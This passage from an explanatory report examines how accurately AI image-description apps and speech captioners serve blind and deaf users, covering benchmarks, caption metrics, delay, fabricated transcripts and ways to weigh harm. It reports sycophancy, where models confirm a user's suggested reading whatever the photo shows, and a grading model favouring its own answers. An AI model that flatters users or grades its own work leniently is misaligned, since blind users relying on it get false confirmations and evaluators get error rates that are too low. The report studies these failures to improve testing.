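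Another task was to transcribe pictures of braille. Seven of the eight models tested scored 10 or less on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct text, while Qwen2-VL scored 74. After extra training on braille, a model that had scored 8.5 reached about 85, so its low score evidently came from a lack of examples rather than an inability to learn. Models may also lack examples of the equipment that blind people use. One mistook a liquid level indicator, which beeps when a cup is nearly full, for a measuring cup.

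This benchmark tested 12 downloadable models that are now old, while most apps for blind people run on commercial models. Two benchmarks from 2026 are more current, but neither gives an error rate for an image description app.

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 761 videos totaling 47 hours. Blind and low-vision people recorded 530 of them, and annotators who had studied those recordings filmed the rest. The models had to answer questions, warn of steps, obstacles and other events on the route before the user reached them, and keep quiet when there was nothing to report. The models struggled most with the warnings. The benchmark also tests whether a model tells the user when the picture has become unusable, for instance because something is covering the lens, which a human helper on a video call would mention at once.

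*VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find faults in answers meant for blind people. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 insert one fault into each of a set of good answers to questions about videos, then asked seven models to identify the kind of fault from a list of 12. A model could name two kinds and got credit if either was right. GPT-5.4 succeeded 52.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%, while none of the downloadable models got above 25%. Even the two best models did consistently badly with omissions, contradictions within an answer, and cases where the assistant should have asked the user for clarification.

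Even when GPT-5.4 had the easier task of choosing between a good answer and its faulty copy, rather than naming the fault, it picked the good one regardless of order in only 65% of cases. It also chose its own answer over the reference answer 94% of the time. Researchers increasingly use models to grade other models because human graders are expensive. If the grader misses omissions and favours answers like its own, the measured error rate will be too low. This risk is greatest for developers who use the same model to answer and to grade.

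### Failures of released apps

Among released products, Be My AI has the best-documented failures. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues, at the University of Maryland and the University of Texas, tested versions 6.0 to 6.3 and recorded 418 interactions. They published 408 of them, including the images and conversations, with some details redacted, so anyone can check the app's descriptions against the images.

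The study does not give an error rate, because the researchers recorded whether users thought they had reached their goal. Of the 302 diary interactions where users followed up with up to 60 words, 83% counted as successful. This is well above the 57% of questions that the Cornell researchers scored as correct. The studies covered different apps and tasks and counted different units, so Be My AI may really have been the better assistant. But a user who believes a wrong answer counts it as a success, as presumably happened with some of the misread microwave panels and washing machine knobs. The success rate reported by users is therefore an upper limit on the rate a sighted scorer would find, at least for questions of fact.

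Xie and colleagues (2025) interviewed long-term users of Be My AI. According to a summary by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, the users reported wordy or vague descriptions and trouble with controls such as the rotary knobs on appliances. Interviews like these show which problems recur, but without the photos nobody can establish how often the app was wrong.

In *Lost in Instructions* (Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026), blind people tried to assemble, operate and repair products with manuals and AI help. According to a summary by a11y-paradise, an accessibility website, 64% of the AI responses contained hallucinations. That is almost three times the Cornell figure, but it covers several types of hallucination, including "contextual" ones, and may include responses that the Cornell team would have counted as true but unhelpful. The task was also harder, because an instruction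 such as "attach the left bracket" requires the assistant to relate the manual to the state of the half-built object. Sometimes the AI described the picture in general terms when the user had asked about a particular step.

Anecdotes are even weaker evidence. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes two participants in research by the American Foundation for the Blind. One had asked an AI tool how to use a tube of skin medication and heard "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The other had used AI to read tax forms and got information that would have led to serious mistakes in the tax return. The quotations do not include the names of the apps or the dates, and no photo shows whether the medication label was legible.

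There is no particular reason to doubt either story, but both people caught the error, one because chewing a tablet made no sense for a product in a tube and the other by asking a human. Users can only report the errors they notice. A collection of such stories will therefore contain many absurd mistakes and few plausible ones, such as "100 mg" for "200 mg", which will make errors seem easier to catch than they are.

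Opinion surveys also depend on users noticing errors. The American Foundation for the Blind's *The AI Quagmire* (2026) draws on a survey of 1,735 American adults, 1,070 of them with disabilities. Among those who used AI for visual descriptions, 8% thought the descriptions were extremely accurate and 57% mostly accurate. These ratings may be too favourable, because respondents could not account for errors they had missed.

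### Bad photos and small print

Many of the errors in these studies begin with the photo. In about one in six of the interactions in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' diary study, the user's first photo did not show the necessary information legibly. One participant photographed bottles from many angles and distances and asked the app how to improve the picture, but never got a clear one. Another took three photos of a razor's box without capturing the side with the instructions.

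A system can misread small print even when the original photo is sharp, and the user can't hear that this has happened and may not suspect it. A phone photo can be 4,000 pixels wide, and many systems shrink it before the model processes it. If the system shrinks it to 1,000 pixels wide, a digit that was 24 pixels tall is only six pixels tall, and a 6 looks much like an 8. Moving the camera closer makes the print larger, but it also makes it easier to miss the label, especially for someone who can't see the screen. On a pill bottle, the label also curves away from the camera, so part of each line is squeezed or out of view.

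A model can misread a dial even when it reads all the text around it correctly. On a washing machine, for example, the chosen programme depends on where a small mark on the knob points. Photographing the knob from one side makes this harder to judge, because the knob sticks out from the panel and its mark seems to line up with the neighbouring setting.

### Unusual scenes

Even when an image is clear, a model can answer according to what is usual instead of what the image shows. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests models on ordinary pictures and on pictures that defy common sense, for example by showing an unusual number of something. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 got 93% right for the ordinary pictures and 64% for the strange ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 88% right for the ordinary pictures and 90% for the strange ones.

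Blind people did not take these photos, and newer versions of both models are out. But if expectations mislead one model and not the other, such models don't inevitably have this problem, and two apps that do equally well on ordinary pictures may differ greatly on unusual ones. Blind people often need the answer most in unusual cases. Someone who has taken the same 100 mg tablets for years gains little from hearing "100 mg" again, but needs to know when the pharmacy supplies a different strength. A model that assumes the usual dose will get this wrong.

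### Directions and moving scenes

To say where something is, an assistant needs a point of reference that the user shares. Be My AI gave positions relative to the picture, such as "top left of the image", which several participants in Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study found hard to use. Even a correct answer can send the user's hand to the wrong place, because someone who can't see the picture doesn't know exactly where its edges are. If the phone is tilted, the top of the picture also doesn't point straight up. Participants wanted directions relative to their hand or a familiar object. One got more useful answers after explaining that she was blind and couldn't see what was in the frame.

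Distance is difficult to judge from any single photo. In a simple camera, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

h = f × H/Z

where f is a constant of the lens. A 20 cm box one metre away therefore looks as tall as a 40 cm box two metres away. The model has to guess from the usual size of such boxes, and an unusual box will throw it off. Be My AI generally avoided estimating distances and dimensions. When a participant asked it to guess the depth of some snow, it declined.

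Other models have been less cautious. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026) describes a test in which Claude directed the user to walk eight steps straight ahead. For the same scene, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly described a chair as having things on it and reported that no other chairs were available. The second error would have left a blind person standing when a seat was free. Both of these models are older ones.

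In a moving scene, an answer can also be wrong because it comes too late. At a walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second, a user moves nearly three metres during a two-second delay. If the assistant then mentions a step, its answer correctly describes the frame it processed but no longer matches the user's position. A benchmark that scores only the wording would mark that answer correct, which is why Liu and colleagues recorded when each event in their reminder task began and ended.

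Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite tests in which live video prototypes using GPT-4o handled simple questions about still scenes well but failed when the scene was changing and users wanted spatial guidance. It is harder to establish how often today's live assistants fail on a street. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 108 studies related to navigation aids and found that few involved blind or low-vision participants and that researchers tested their systems in too many different ways for easy comparison.

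### Questions that suggest their own answer

Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Part of the reason is that a model predicts the next piece of text using the text so far, which includes the user's question. If a user asks, "Does it say $69.99?", a reply that repeats the figure becomes more likely, whatever the photo shows. Training can strengthen the effect. Developers tune their models partly on people's ratings of different answers, and Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that raters reward answers that seem helpful and plausible and mark down admissions of uncertainty. Sighted raters could compare an answer with the picture, but they may not check every detail.

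The diary data do not show how common this is. The Cornell app did better on requests to confirm something than on open questions about text, but the confirmation requests were about easier things, such as whether there were two men in a photo. The researchers also do not say how many of the wrong confirmations repeated the user's own guess. Still, the wording of a question is one of the few causes of error that a blind user can control. The man with the tablets would do better to ask "What strength are these?" than "Are these the 100 mg ones?"

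## How caption errors are counted and what the counts miss

Image descriptions have no agreed measure of accuracy, but speech recognition has long had one, the word error rate. A tester lines up the captions with a correct transcript and counts the words that are wrong (substitutions, S), missing (deletions, D) or added (insertions, I). If the speaker said N words,

word error rate = (S + D + I)/N

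Suppose a nurse tells a deaf woman on the phone, "Do not take it with milk." If the caption leaves out "not", it reverses the instruction. One of six words is missing, so the word error rate is 1/6, or about 17%. Leaving out "it" gives the same rate, although the resulting caption, "Do not take with milk", is clumsy but safe. In a 600-word call, either mistake adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the rate.

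Formatting differences can raise the word error rate more than a change in meaning does. If the transcript has "two hundred milligrams" and the caption has "200 mg", a plain comparison counts three errors in three words. It counts only one if the caption has "one hundred milligrams", which is the wrong dose. Testers therefore convert both texts to a common format before counting, but their rules differ. *OpenWER* (Kuhn and Zimmermann, 2026) applied three sets of rules to the same transcripts in 52 languages and got average word error rates of 36%, 40% and 43%. A limit such as 10% means little unless it specifies the conversion rules.

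### Weighting errors by importance

Researchers have tried to make serious errors count for more in two main ways. One is to have software estimate the importance of each error, which Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, did with a measure called ACE (Automated-Caption Evaluation). It gives each error an impact score

I = 0.65U + 0.35M

M is the distance in meaning between the correct word and the word in the caption. It is small for "request" in place of "requested" and large for "launch" in place of "college". U is how hard the correct word is to predict from the words around it. The software lists the 20 likeliest words for that position, with a probability p for each, and calculates

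U = −Σ p log p

scaled to lie between 0 and 1. U is high when many words would fit about equally well. The idea is that a reader can fill in a predictable word, such as "dog" in "the dog was barking at the mailman", but not the day in "the meeting is scheduled on Monday".

The score for a sentence depends on its worst error. If n is the number of errors,

ACE = (largest I)/(log N − log n)

and a higher score means a worse caption.

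The nurse's sentence shows a weakness of this approach, because ACE can score losing "it" as a worse error than losing "not". A missing word has no replacement to compare it with, so ACE sets M by the word's length, at 0.05 per letter. That gives 0.15 for "not" and 0.10 for "it", so the difference in score depends mostly on U. U is lower for "not" because few other words fit in "Do … take it with milk", whereas "Do not take … with milk" could contain "it", "this", "these" or the name of a medicine. With invented but plausible U values of 0.3 for "not" and 0.6 for "it", the ACE scores are 0.14 for "not" and 0.24 for "it". A reader who knew that a word was missing after "Do" could easily guess it, but "Do take it with milk" has no visible gap, so the reader has no reason to guess.

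Kafle and Huenerfauth tested ACE with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, who rated 45 pairs of captions for a staged business meeting on a ten-step scale from useless to useful. The two captions in each pair had the same word error rate but different ACE scores. Participants rated the caption with the better ACE score higher, by a median of 2.5 steps. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE and only 0.11 with the word error rate. The comparison favoured ACE, however, because the researchers had kept the word error rates between about 20% and 30%, which limited how closely they could track the ratings.

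A later version, ACE2, estimates the importance of words with a neural network that takes in more context, so it may handle "not" better. But for passages longer than a sentence, Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues (2024), in *How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television*, averaged the scores of all the sentences, as ACE2's developers advised. With averaging, one reversed instruction among 20 accurate sentences has little effect on the result.

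The other approach is to have trained people judge how serious each error is. In the NER model, which regulators in several countries use for live television,

NER score = (N − E − R)/N × 100

N here is the number of words in the captions, not the number spoken. E is the total weight of editing errors, such as leaving out a point, and R is the total weight of recognition errors, such as "flower" for "flour". Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, set out the weights:

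- A minor error costs 0.25. The viewer can still follow the meaning.
- A standard error costs 0.5. Information is lost, or the text is confusing, as when "Halloween" becomes "hell of even".
- A serious error costs 1. The caption makes sense but is false, as when a 15% cut in public spending becomes 50%.

A score of 98 or more counts as good. Dropping "not" from the nurse's sentence is a serious error, so the five-word caption scores (5 − 1)/5 × 100, or 80. Dropping "it" is at most a minor error, so the caption would score at least 95.

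| Caption | Word error rate | ACE (assumed U) | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do take it with milk" | 17% | 0.14 | 80 |
| "Do not take with milk" | 17% | 0.24 | 95 |

Of the three measures, only NER ranks these two captions correctly, because it gives the most weight to errors that produce a believable falsehood, which are also the ones a deaf reader is least likely to detect. NER is less strict about omissions. A skipped 12-word sentence counts as 12 word errors, but NER usually deducts only half a point for it, although Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker acknowledge that viewers may not notice the gap.

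NER also allows for good editing. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker give an example in which a captioner cuts "well, you know", "I mean" and similar padding from a rambling remark. The caption is only 52% accurate by word error rate, but the cuts don't lower its NER score because they remove no information.

The pass mark is a poor guide to safety. In 1,000 words of captions, or about seven minutes of speech, a passing score of 98 allows errors with a total weight of 20, which could be 80 missing commas or 20 serious errors that state believable falsehoods. That may suit a talk show but would be far too lenient for a clinic, where a requirement should limit serious errors separately.

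### What viewers thought of the captions

A caption metric can be precise and still have little to do with how well captions serve their readers. In *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) compared word error rate, ACE2 and NER with viewers' ratings. All but one of the researchers are deaf or hard of hearing, and they work at Gallaudet University in Washington, which mainly serves deaf and hard-of-hearing students.

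The researchers recorded 70 clips of live American television, none longer than two minutes, from news, financial programmes, sport, talk shows and competitions. Each clip had two sets of captions. One was the broadcaster's own, probably written by people in most cases, though only the broadcasters know. The other came from a speech recogniser made by AppTek, which supplies live captions to American broadcasters. The researchers showed each set with and without a delay, which made four conditions.

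All 216 participants used captions regularly, and most were deaf or hard of hearing. Each watched 16 clips, four in each condition, and 86 returned to watch another 16, for a total of 4,832 rated viewings. After each clip, participants rated the caption quality and their own understanding on scales from 1 to 7.

| Captions | Delay | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
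| Broadcast | As broadcast, typically 7–12 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Automatic | About 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

When the captions had no delay, viewers rated the two kinds about equally. The researchers calculated how closely each measure correlated with the clips' average quality ratings. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. The signs differ because higher scores mean worse captions for word error rate and ACE2 but better captions for NER.

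| Measure | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Word error rate accounts for 47% of the variation in viewers' ratings of broadcast captions but only 15% for automatic captions, as measured by the squared correlation. ACE2 and NER take more work, but they matched viewers' opinions no more closely than word error rate, which is a plain count of wrong words.

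The three measures may not be equally good at finding dangerous errors. Viewers' ratings don't reflect errors the viewers failed to notice, so a measure that penalises a dropped "not" may differ from the ratings because it counts an error viewers missed. But the ratings are good evidence of whether captions are confusing, tiring or hard to follow.

The weaker correlation between scores and ratings for automatic captions might be partly a statistical effect. Their word error rates varied less from clip to clip than those of broadcast captions, and less variation tends to lower a correlation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the NER scores of automatic captions varied more than those of broadcast captions but still correlated less with the ratings.

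The study used one company's recogniser, and about three quarters of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree. People who read English with more difficulty might rank the captions differently.

### One rule for every technology

Organisations of deaf people in the United States want caption rules to be technology-neutral, applying the same standard whether a person or a machine writes the captions. This works only if a given score represents the same quality in both cases. Thompson and colleagues found that none of the three measures meets this condition.

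Broadcast captions had an average word error rate of 34%, twice the 17% for automatic captions, yet viewers rated the two about the same when neither was late. Human captioners who can't keep up leave out words or whole sentences, and each missing word counts as an error, while speech recognisers tend to write down nearly everything. Automatic captions also scored better on ACE2, but by less. Broadcast captions scored slightly better on NER, with an average of 95.3 against 94.3, because its raters also penalised missing speaker labels and bad punctuation.

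Which captions pass would therefore depend on the measure used. Thompson and colleagues published the scores for every clip, so different rules can be tested. With a maximum word error rate of 20%, 51 of the 70 automatic captions would pass but only 17 of the broadcast ones. With a minimum NER score of 98, only four automatic and 11 broadcast captions would pass. For one news clip, the automatic captions had a word error rate of 4.7% and the broadcast captions 27.9%, but only the broadcast captions reached an NER score of 98.

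Even the same measure can give very different results when different teams apply it. In *Fit for What Purpose?*, Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen (2025) scored Lexi, AI-Media's automatic captioning software, on videos they normally use to certify human captioners. It averaged an NER score of 98.6 in English and 98.3 in Spanish, about four points above the Gallaudet figure for AppTek. Part of the gap may come from the software and part from the videos, which included lectures and interviews rather than game shows. The Gallaudet raters also followed American guidelines from 2008 that were written for human captioners. A rule that requires "98 under NER" would need to specify the scoring instructions and test material as well as the number.

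A rule can stay neutral between human and machine captioners by limiting particular failures instead of a combined score. A caption that reverses a nurse's advice does the same harm whoever wrote it, so the same limits on delay and on serious errors per 1,000 spoken words could apply to both. Thompson and colleagues are wary of any single target, because broadcasters might work towards the number and neglect viewers whose needs it doesn't capture. Participants often had widely different opinions of the same clip.

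### Delay

None of the three formulas includes delay, although delay affected ratings more than the caption source did. The broadcast delay, which averaged 8.5 seconds, lowered ratings on the seven-point scale by 1.4 points for quality and 0.9 for understanding. The two-second delay of the automatic captions lowered them by 0.4 and 0.2 points. Among the broadcast captions, longer delays generally led to bigger drops.

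At 150 words a minute, captions that are 8.5 seconds late are about 21 words behind the speaker. By then the picture may show someone else talking, or a crowd cheering a goal that hasn't appeared in the captions yet. Several participants said they could follow captions with mistakes more easily than late ones.

Hard-of-hearing participants were the most bothered by the delay, and rated broadcast captions about two points lower with it than without it. They were more likely to listen while reading, and a long delay makes it hard to check the text against the sound, so the delay probably also lowers the rate at which they detect errors.

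Caption accuracy trades off against delay. A human captioner has to hear a phrase before typing or repeating it, and may spend further seconds correcting a serious mistake. Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen give average delays of 4 to 7 seconds for human captions in Britain and the United States and about 10 seconds in Spain, compared with 2 to 3 seconds for automatic captions. Software can also gain accuracy by waiting, because the next few words often make clear what the last one was. Developers could meet a limit on errors alone by adding delay, or a limit on delay alone by letting the software guess, so the test has to measure both in the same run. Delay matters most on the phone, where an eight-second pause before each reply would make the other person think the call had dropped.

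### Speakers, sounds and punctuation

Before calculating the word error rate, testers usually strip out punctuation, speaker labels and notes such as "[music]". Captions can therefore get a perfect score without showing who is speaking or that an alarm is ringing. *Captioned Doesn't Always Mean Accessible* (2026), by WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, argues that automatic tools now often get the dialogue right in recorded video, but that viewers also need speaker names, descriptions of meaningful sounds and good timing.

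Speaker labels were Lexi's main weakness. When Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen counted missing and wrong labels, the score for a primary school science lesson fell from 99.0 to 97.9, below the pass mark, and the score for a podcast with four young celebrities fell from 97.4 to 95.3. The raters classed most of the label errors as minor, but admitted that they could have classed many as standard, which would have lowered the scores further. In a medical appointment with a doctor, a nurse and a relative present, the meaning of "you can stop taking them" depends on who says it.

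Punctuation errors made up 65% of Lexi's errors in English. Most were harmless, such as a missing question mark, but some changed the meaning. One speaker said they had enjoyed talking to a woman and had hated something in school. Because of a misplaced full stop, the caption read as if the speaker had enjoyed talking to her in school and hated something unspecified. A nurse might say, "Stop taking it if you feel sick. Call us on Monday." If the caption reads "Stop taking it. If you feel sick, call us on Monday", every word is right, so the word error rate is zero, but a patient who follows the caption stops taking a medicine she needs.

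Recognisers with similar word error rates can differ greatly in how accurately they punctuate. Kuhn and Zimmermann ran 1,000 short English recordings through ten systems in December 2024. Deepgram's and IBM's systems had word error rates of 20% and 22%, but their punctuation error rates were 24% and 98%.

Lexi also censored some words. When a speaker mentioned a judge's opinion on pornography, the caption ended at "opinion on". In a conversation about sexual health, a filter like this could remove words that a patient needs.

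Of Lexi's errors in English, only 0.8% were serious and 10% were standard, compared with about 5% and 35% in earlier studies of live captions. If the total number of errors were the same, Lexi's captions would contain about a sixth as many serious errors, which are believable falsehoods.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes produce sentences when nobody is talking, which would be called fabrications in an image description. Word error rate doesn't distinguish these from other errors, so six invented words in a 600-word call add one percentage point, the same as six misspelled names. If a recording contains no speech, the rate is undefined because N, the number of words spoken, is zero.

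The problem became widely known through Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released publicly in 2022. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues reported that about 1% of its transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) recounts that about 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful or misleading, and that they were more common in recordings with long pauses. Whisper was also more likely to invent text when transcribing people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

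Later researchers tested the worst case by giving Whisper audio with no speech in it. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes how the type and length of a sound affect the text Whisper produces. The large-v3 version produced text for 40% of the recordings, often stock phrases like those in subtitles. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports 87% for the same version with a different set of sounds, which shows how much the result depends on the test. Both tests used audio chosen to cause errors, so neither figure predicts how often a caption user will see invented text.

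Newer recognisers still produce text when there is no speech, though apparently less often. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did so for 25% of the files containing only noise, and FunASR did for 29%. The paper's own model, trained to take account of unclear signals, did so for 4.5%. General-purpose models that accept sound also vary. *MECAT* (2025) includes two clips with no discernible speech. A small version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported a voice saying "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either. Two clips are too few to rank the models, but they show that the error isn't inevitable.

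Developers can considerably reduce how often Whisper invents text when no one is speaking. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the model's internal signals while it ran, which lowered the rate they had measured from 87% to 27%. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting such errors by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), retraining lowered the share of silent clips with invented text from 62% to 2.4%. But on real recordings without voices, the retrained model still wrote words 48% of the time, down from nearly 100%.

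A recogniser can also avoid inventing speech by writing less, but then it misses real speech. In the same comparison, one version of Whisper produced text on only 17% of silent clips, far fewer than the original, but it deleted 58% of repeated speech. People often repeat what matters most, as in "No, no, not with milk." A requirement that limits invented text therefore also needs to limit missing text, or a recogniser could pass by producing no text at all.

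Many products filter the recording so that the recogniser receives only the parts that seem to contain a voice, or they delete phrases that Whisper is known to invent. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that these protections can disappear when a company runs the model in different software. Two apps with the same recogniser may therefore behave differently during a pause, so a tester has to test the app itself. Apps with different recognisers may also share the fault, because several newer models learned from transcripts that Whisper produced.

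*Calm-Whisper* plays down invented text in recordings that contain speech, on the grounds that reviewers can usually recognise and filter it out. That may be true for an office that checks its transcripts against the recording, but a deaf person on a live call has no reviewer. If "Thank you" appears while a clinic has her on hold, she may well believe that someone has come back on the line.

### Differences between speakers and settings

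Averages hide large differences in captions too. Even in the Gallaudet clips, which all came from professional broadcasts, the word error rate of the automatic captions ranged from 2% to 71%. Averaging the published scores by type of programme gives these rates:

| Programme | Automatic captions | Broadcast captions |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 10% | 45% |
| News | 11% | 15% |
| Talk show | 14% | 38% |
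| Sport | 21% | 41% |
| Competition | 30% | 27% |

The recogniser did best on financial programmes, even though they are full of jargon and numbers. Technical vocabulary is evidently not a great obstacle when one person speaks clearly into a good microphone. The recogniser did worst on competitions, perhaps because they have music, applause and excited people talking over each other. Lexi similarly handled specialised terms and fast speech by one person better than quick exchanges among several people, and no video dominated by such exchanges reached 98 in either language.

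Financial jargon may be easier to recognise than medical vocabulary, though. Words like "dividend" are common in recordings of business news, while the name of a new drug may be absent from the recogniser's training data. Thompson and colleagues found that the automatic captions had particular trouble with names uncommon in English. Many drug names are just as uncommon, and some differ from each other by only a sound or two.

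Language affects error rates even more than setting does. In Kuhn and Zimmermann's tests on Common Voice, a collection of volunteer recordings, Whisper had a word error rate of 13% in English. Across 52 languages, the average for Whisper and another multilingual recogniser was 36%. A product that works well in English can be nearly useless in a language with little training data.

Accents and deaf people's own speech are difficult for a similar reason, because recognisers do worse with voices unlike those in their training data. Kafle and Huenerfauth listed strong accents among the causes of errors in 2017. EvolveCaptions, a 2025 system for deaf and hard-of-hearing users that Thompson and colleagues cite, adapts the recogniser to each user during conversation, which reduces the word error rate. This suggests that standard recognisers are a poor fit for some of these users. Neither the Gallaudet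 study nor the test of Lexi gives separate scores for accented or deaf speakers, so their averages could greatly overstate caption accuracy on a call with a nurse who has a strong accent and a bad line.

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 90% of speakers and 30% wrong for the rest. Its average error rate is 7.5%. If the developer reduces the larger group's rate to 3%, the average falls to 5.7%, but the smaller group's rate is still 30%. A deaf patient can't choose a doctor by how well the software recognises the doctor's speech, so a requirement should set a limit for each group of speakers as well as for the average.

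## What an error costs

How strictly errors should be limited depends on the harm they cause when the user acts on them. That harm has little to do with how large the error looks in the output. If an assistant describes a landscape painting as a portrait, nearly every word is wrong, but the user is hardly harmed. If it reads "200 mg" on a tablet label as "100 mg", only one character is wrong, but a man who needs 200 mg will take two tablets and get twice his dose.

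The harm an error does also depends on the user, so a developer can't judge it from the output alone. Leaving "hazelnuts" out of an ingredient list is harmless for most people but could kill someone with an allergy.

### Adding up the harm

For a given task, the expected harm of one answer is

expected harm = Σ pₖ(1 − dₖ)cₖ

The sum covers the kinds of error, such as omissions and misreadings. For each kind k, pₖ is the probability of the error, dₖ is the detection rate, and cₖ is the average cost when the user misses it.

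Suppose two assistants each read 1,000 medicine labels and get 50 wrong, so both are 95% accurate. The first leaves out a warning on 40 labels and misreads the dose on 10. The second leaves out a warning on 10 and misreads the dose on 40. Users know roughly what dose they usually take, so suppose they notice half of the misread doses but none of the missing warnings.

| Per 1,000 labels | Mostly omits | Mostly misreads |
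|---|---|---|
| Undetected omissions | 40 | 10 |
| Undetected misreadings | 5 | 20 |
| Harm if a misreading costs 10 and an omission 1 | 90 | 210 |
| Harm if both cost 1 | 45 | 30 |
| Harm if a misreading costs 1 and an omission 10 | 405 | 120 |

The first set of weights might suit a blood thinner, where a double dose can cause dangerous bleeding and the missing line is an instruction to store the box below 25°C. The last set might suit a vitamin tablet, where a double dose is usually harmless but the missing line is "contains soya" and the user is allergic to soya. With equal weights, the assistant that mostly leaves information out is worse, because users catch fewer of its errors.

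The ranking of these two assistants reverses at the point where an omission does half as much harm as a misreading. Someone choosing between them therefore only needs to judge whether an omission does more or less than half as much harm, and doesn't need exact weights.

The formula leaves out the consequences of errors that the user notices, such as the time it takes to retake a photo. It also produces an average, which can hide a small chance of disaster. One death in 10,000 uses may score the same as a mild stomach ache in every use. Requirements for dangerous tasks should therefore set a separate limit on how often the most serious errors happen.

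### Which errors do most harm

When a blind person is choosing clothes, the worst error is usually a confident misreading, such as calling navy trousers "black", or a false assurance that there is no stain. The user can change clothes if someone points out the mistake at home, but it is too late if they learn of it after a job interview. Hong and Kacorri point out that recognition errors can be dangerous when people rely on an app to control household objects. Reading a cooker knob as "off" when it is on could start a fire.

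The most harmful error in reading a medicine label is a plausible wrong number. The user may remember the answer and repeat the wrong dose every day until the box is empty, so one misreading can lead to 28 wrong doses. Whether the harm is reversible depends on the medicine and how soon somebody notices.

When an assistant reads an allergen list, missing an allergen is worse than inventing one. A user with a nut allergy goes without a snack if the assistant wrongly reports nuts, but may have a severe reaction if it misses them. Prompt treatment can often reverse such a reaction, but it is sometimes fatal. A test of label reading should therefore report the share of allergens the assistant missed separately from the share it invented.

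The worst error an assistant can make at a road is to report that the way is clear when a car is coming. A collision can't be undone, while a false warning delays the user by a few seconds at the kerb. But Zandi and colleagues report that constant warnings can overload a blind traveller's hearing and make navigation worse. Blind people listen to the flow of traffic to judge when to cross, and a white cane or guide dog leaves their ears free to do it. An assistant that talks through the whole crossing could interfere with this listening and make a collision more likely.

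When a deaf patient follows a doctor's explanation through captions, the most harmful errors are those that change the meaning of a sentence but still make sense, such as "it has spread" for "it hasn't spread". The patient can correct the error during the appointment by repeating the point back to the doctor, or afterwards by reading a written summary. But the correction may come too late if she has already agreed to or refused an operation because of the caption.

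In a police interview, a caption error can make a truthful answer sound like a confession. An officer might ask "Did you beat him?" while the caption reads "Did you meet him?", and lipreading would not expose the error because the two words look the same on the lips. A deaf man who once met the victim would answer "yes". The recording would then contain the officer's real question and his answer, but not the caption he read. If he later takes the answer back, he may seem to be changing his story. His lawyer can correct the record only if someone has saved the captions, so the requirements for police or court use should include saving them with the recording. In a courtroom, where several people speak, a wrong speaker label can do similar damage by attributing one witness's words to another.

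Errors are harder to undo when the assistant acts for the user as well as reporting. Sakib and colleagues warn that a mistake in the second step of a ten-step task can carry through the other eight, and recommend that such agents ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. The request has to include details the user can check. If the agent has picked the wrong product, the user could catch the mistake from "two boxes of 200 mg tablets for $18" but not from "Shall I place the order?"

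### Missed alarms and false alarms

The trade-off between kinds of error is clearest in sound alerts. An app scores how closely a sound resembles a smoke alarm and alerts the user if the score passes a threshold. With a lower threshold it catches more real alarms, but it also mistakes more microwave beeps for alarms.

Missing a real alarm is worse than raising a false one. *ProtoSound* (2022) cites surveys in which deaf and hard-of-hearing people generally rank urgent sounds, such as fire alarms and sirens, as the most important, followed by doorbells and footsteps, then appliance beeps. If missing an alarm were 1,000 times as bad as raising a false one, a developer could seemingly justify up to 1,000 extra false alarms to catch one more real one.

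The trouble is that users learn from false alarms. Let s be the share of real alarms that the device detects and r the share of alerts that the user responds to. Then

chance that a real alarm gets a response = s × r

Suppose that a device with a high threshold detects 90% of real alarms and its user responds to 95% of alerts. The chance that the user responds to a real alarm is about 86%. A lower threshold raises detection to 99%, but after months of false alarms the user responds to only 70% of alerts, so the chance falls to about 69%. These invented figures show how a more sensitive device can protect its user less. The harm from a false alarm includes the real alarms that the user later ignores because of it, so a tester can't set the weights for false alarms and missed alarms independently.

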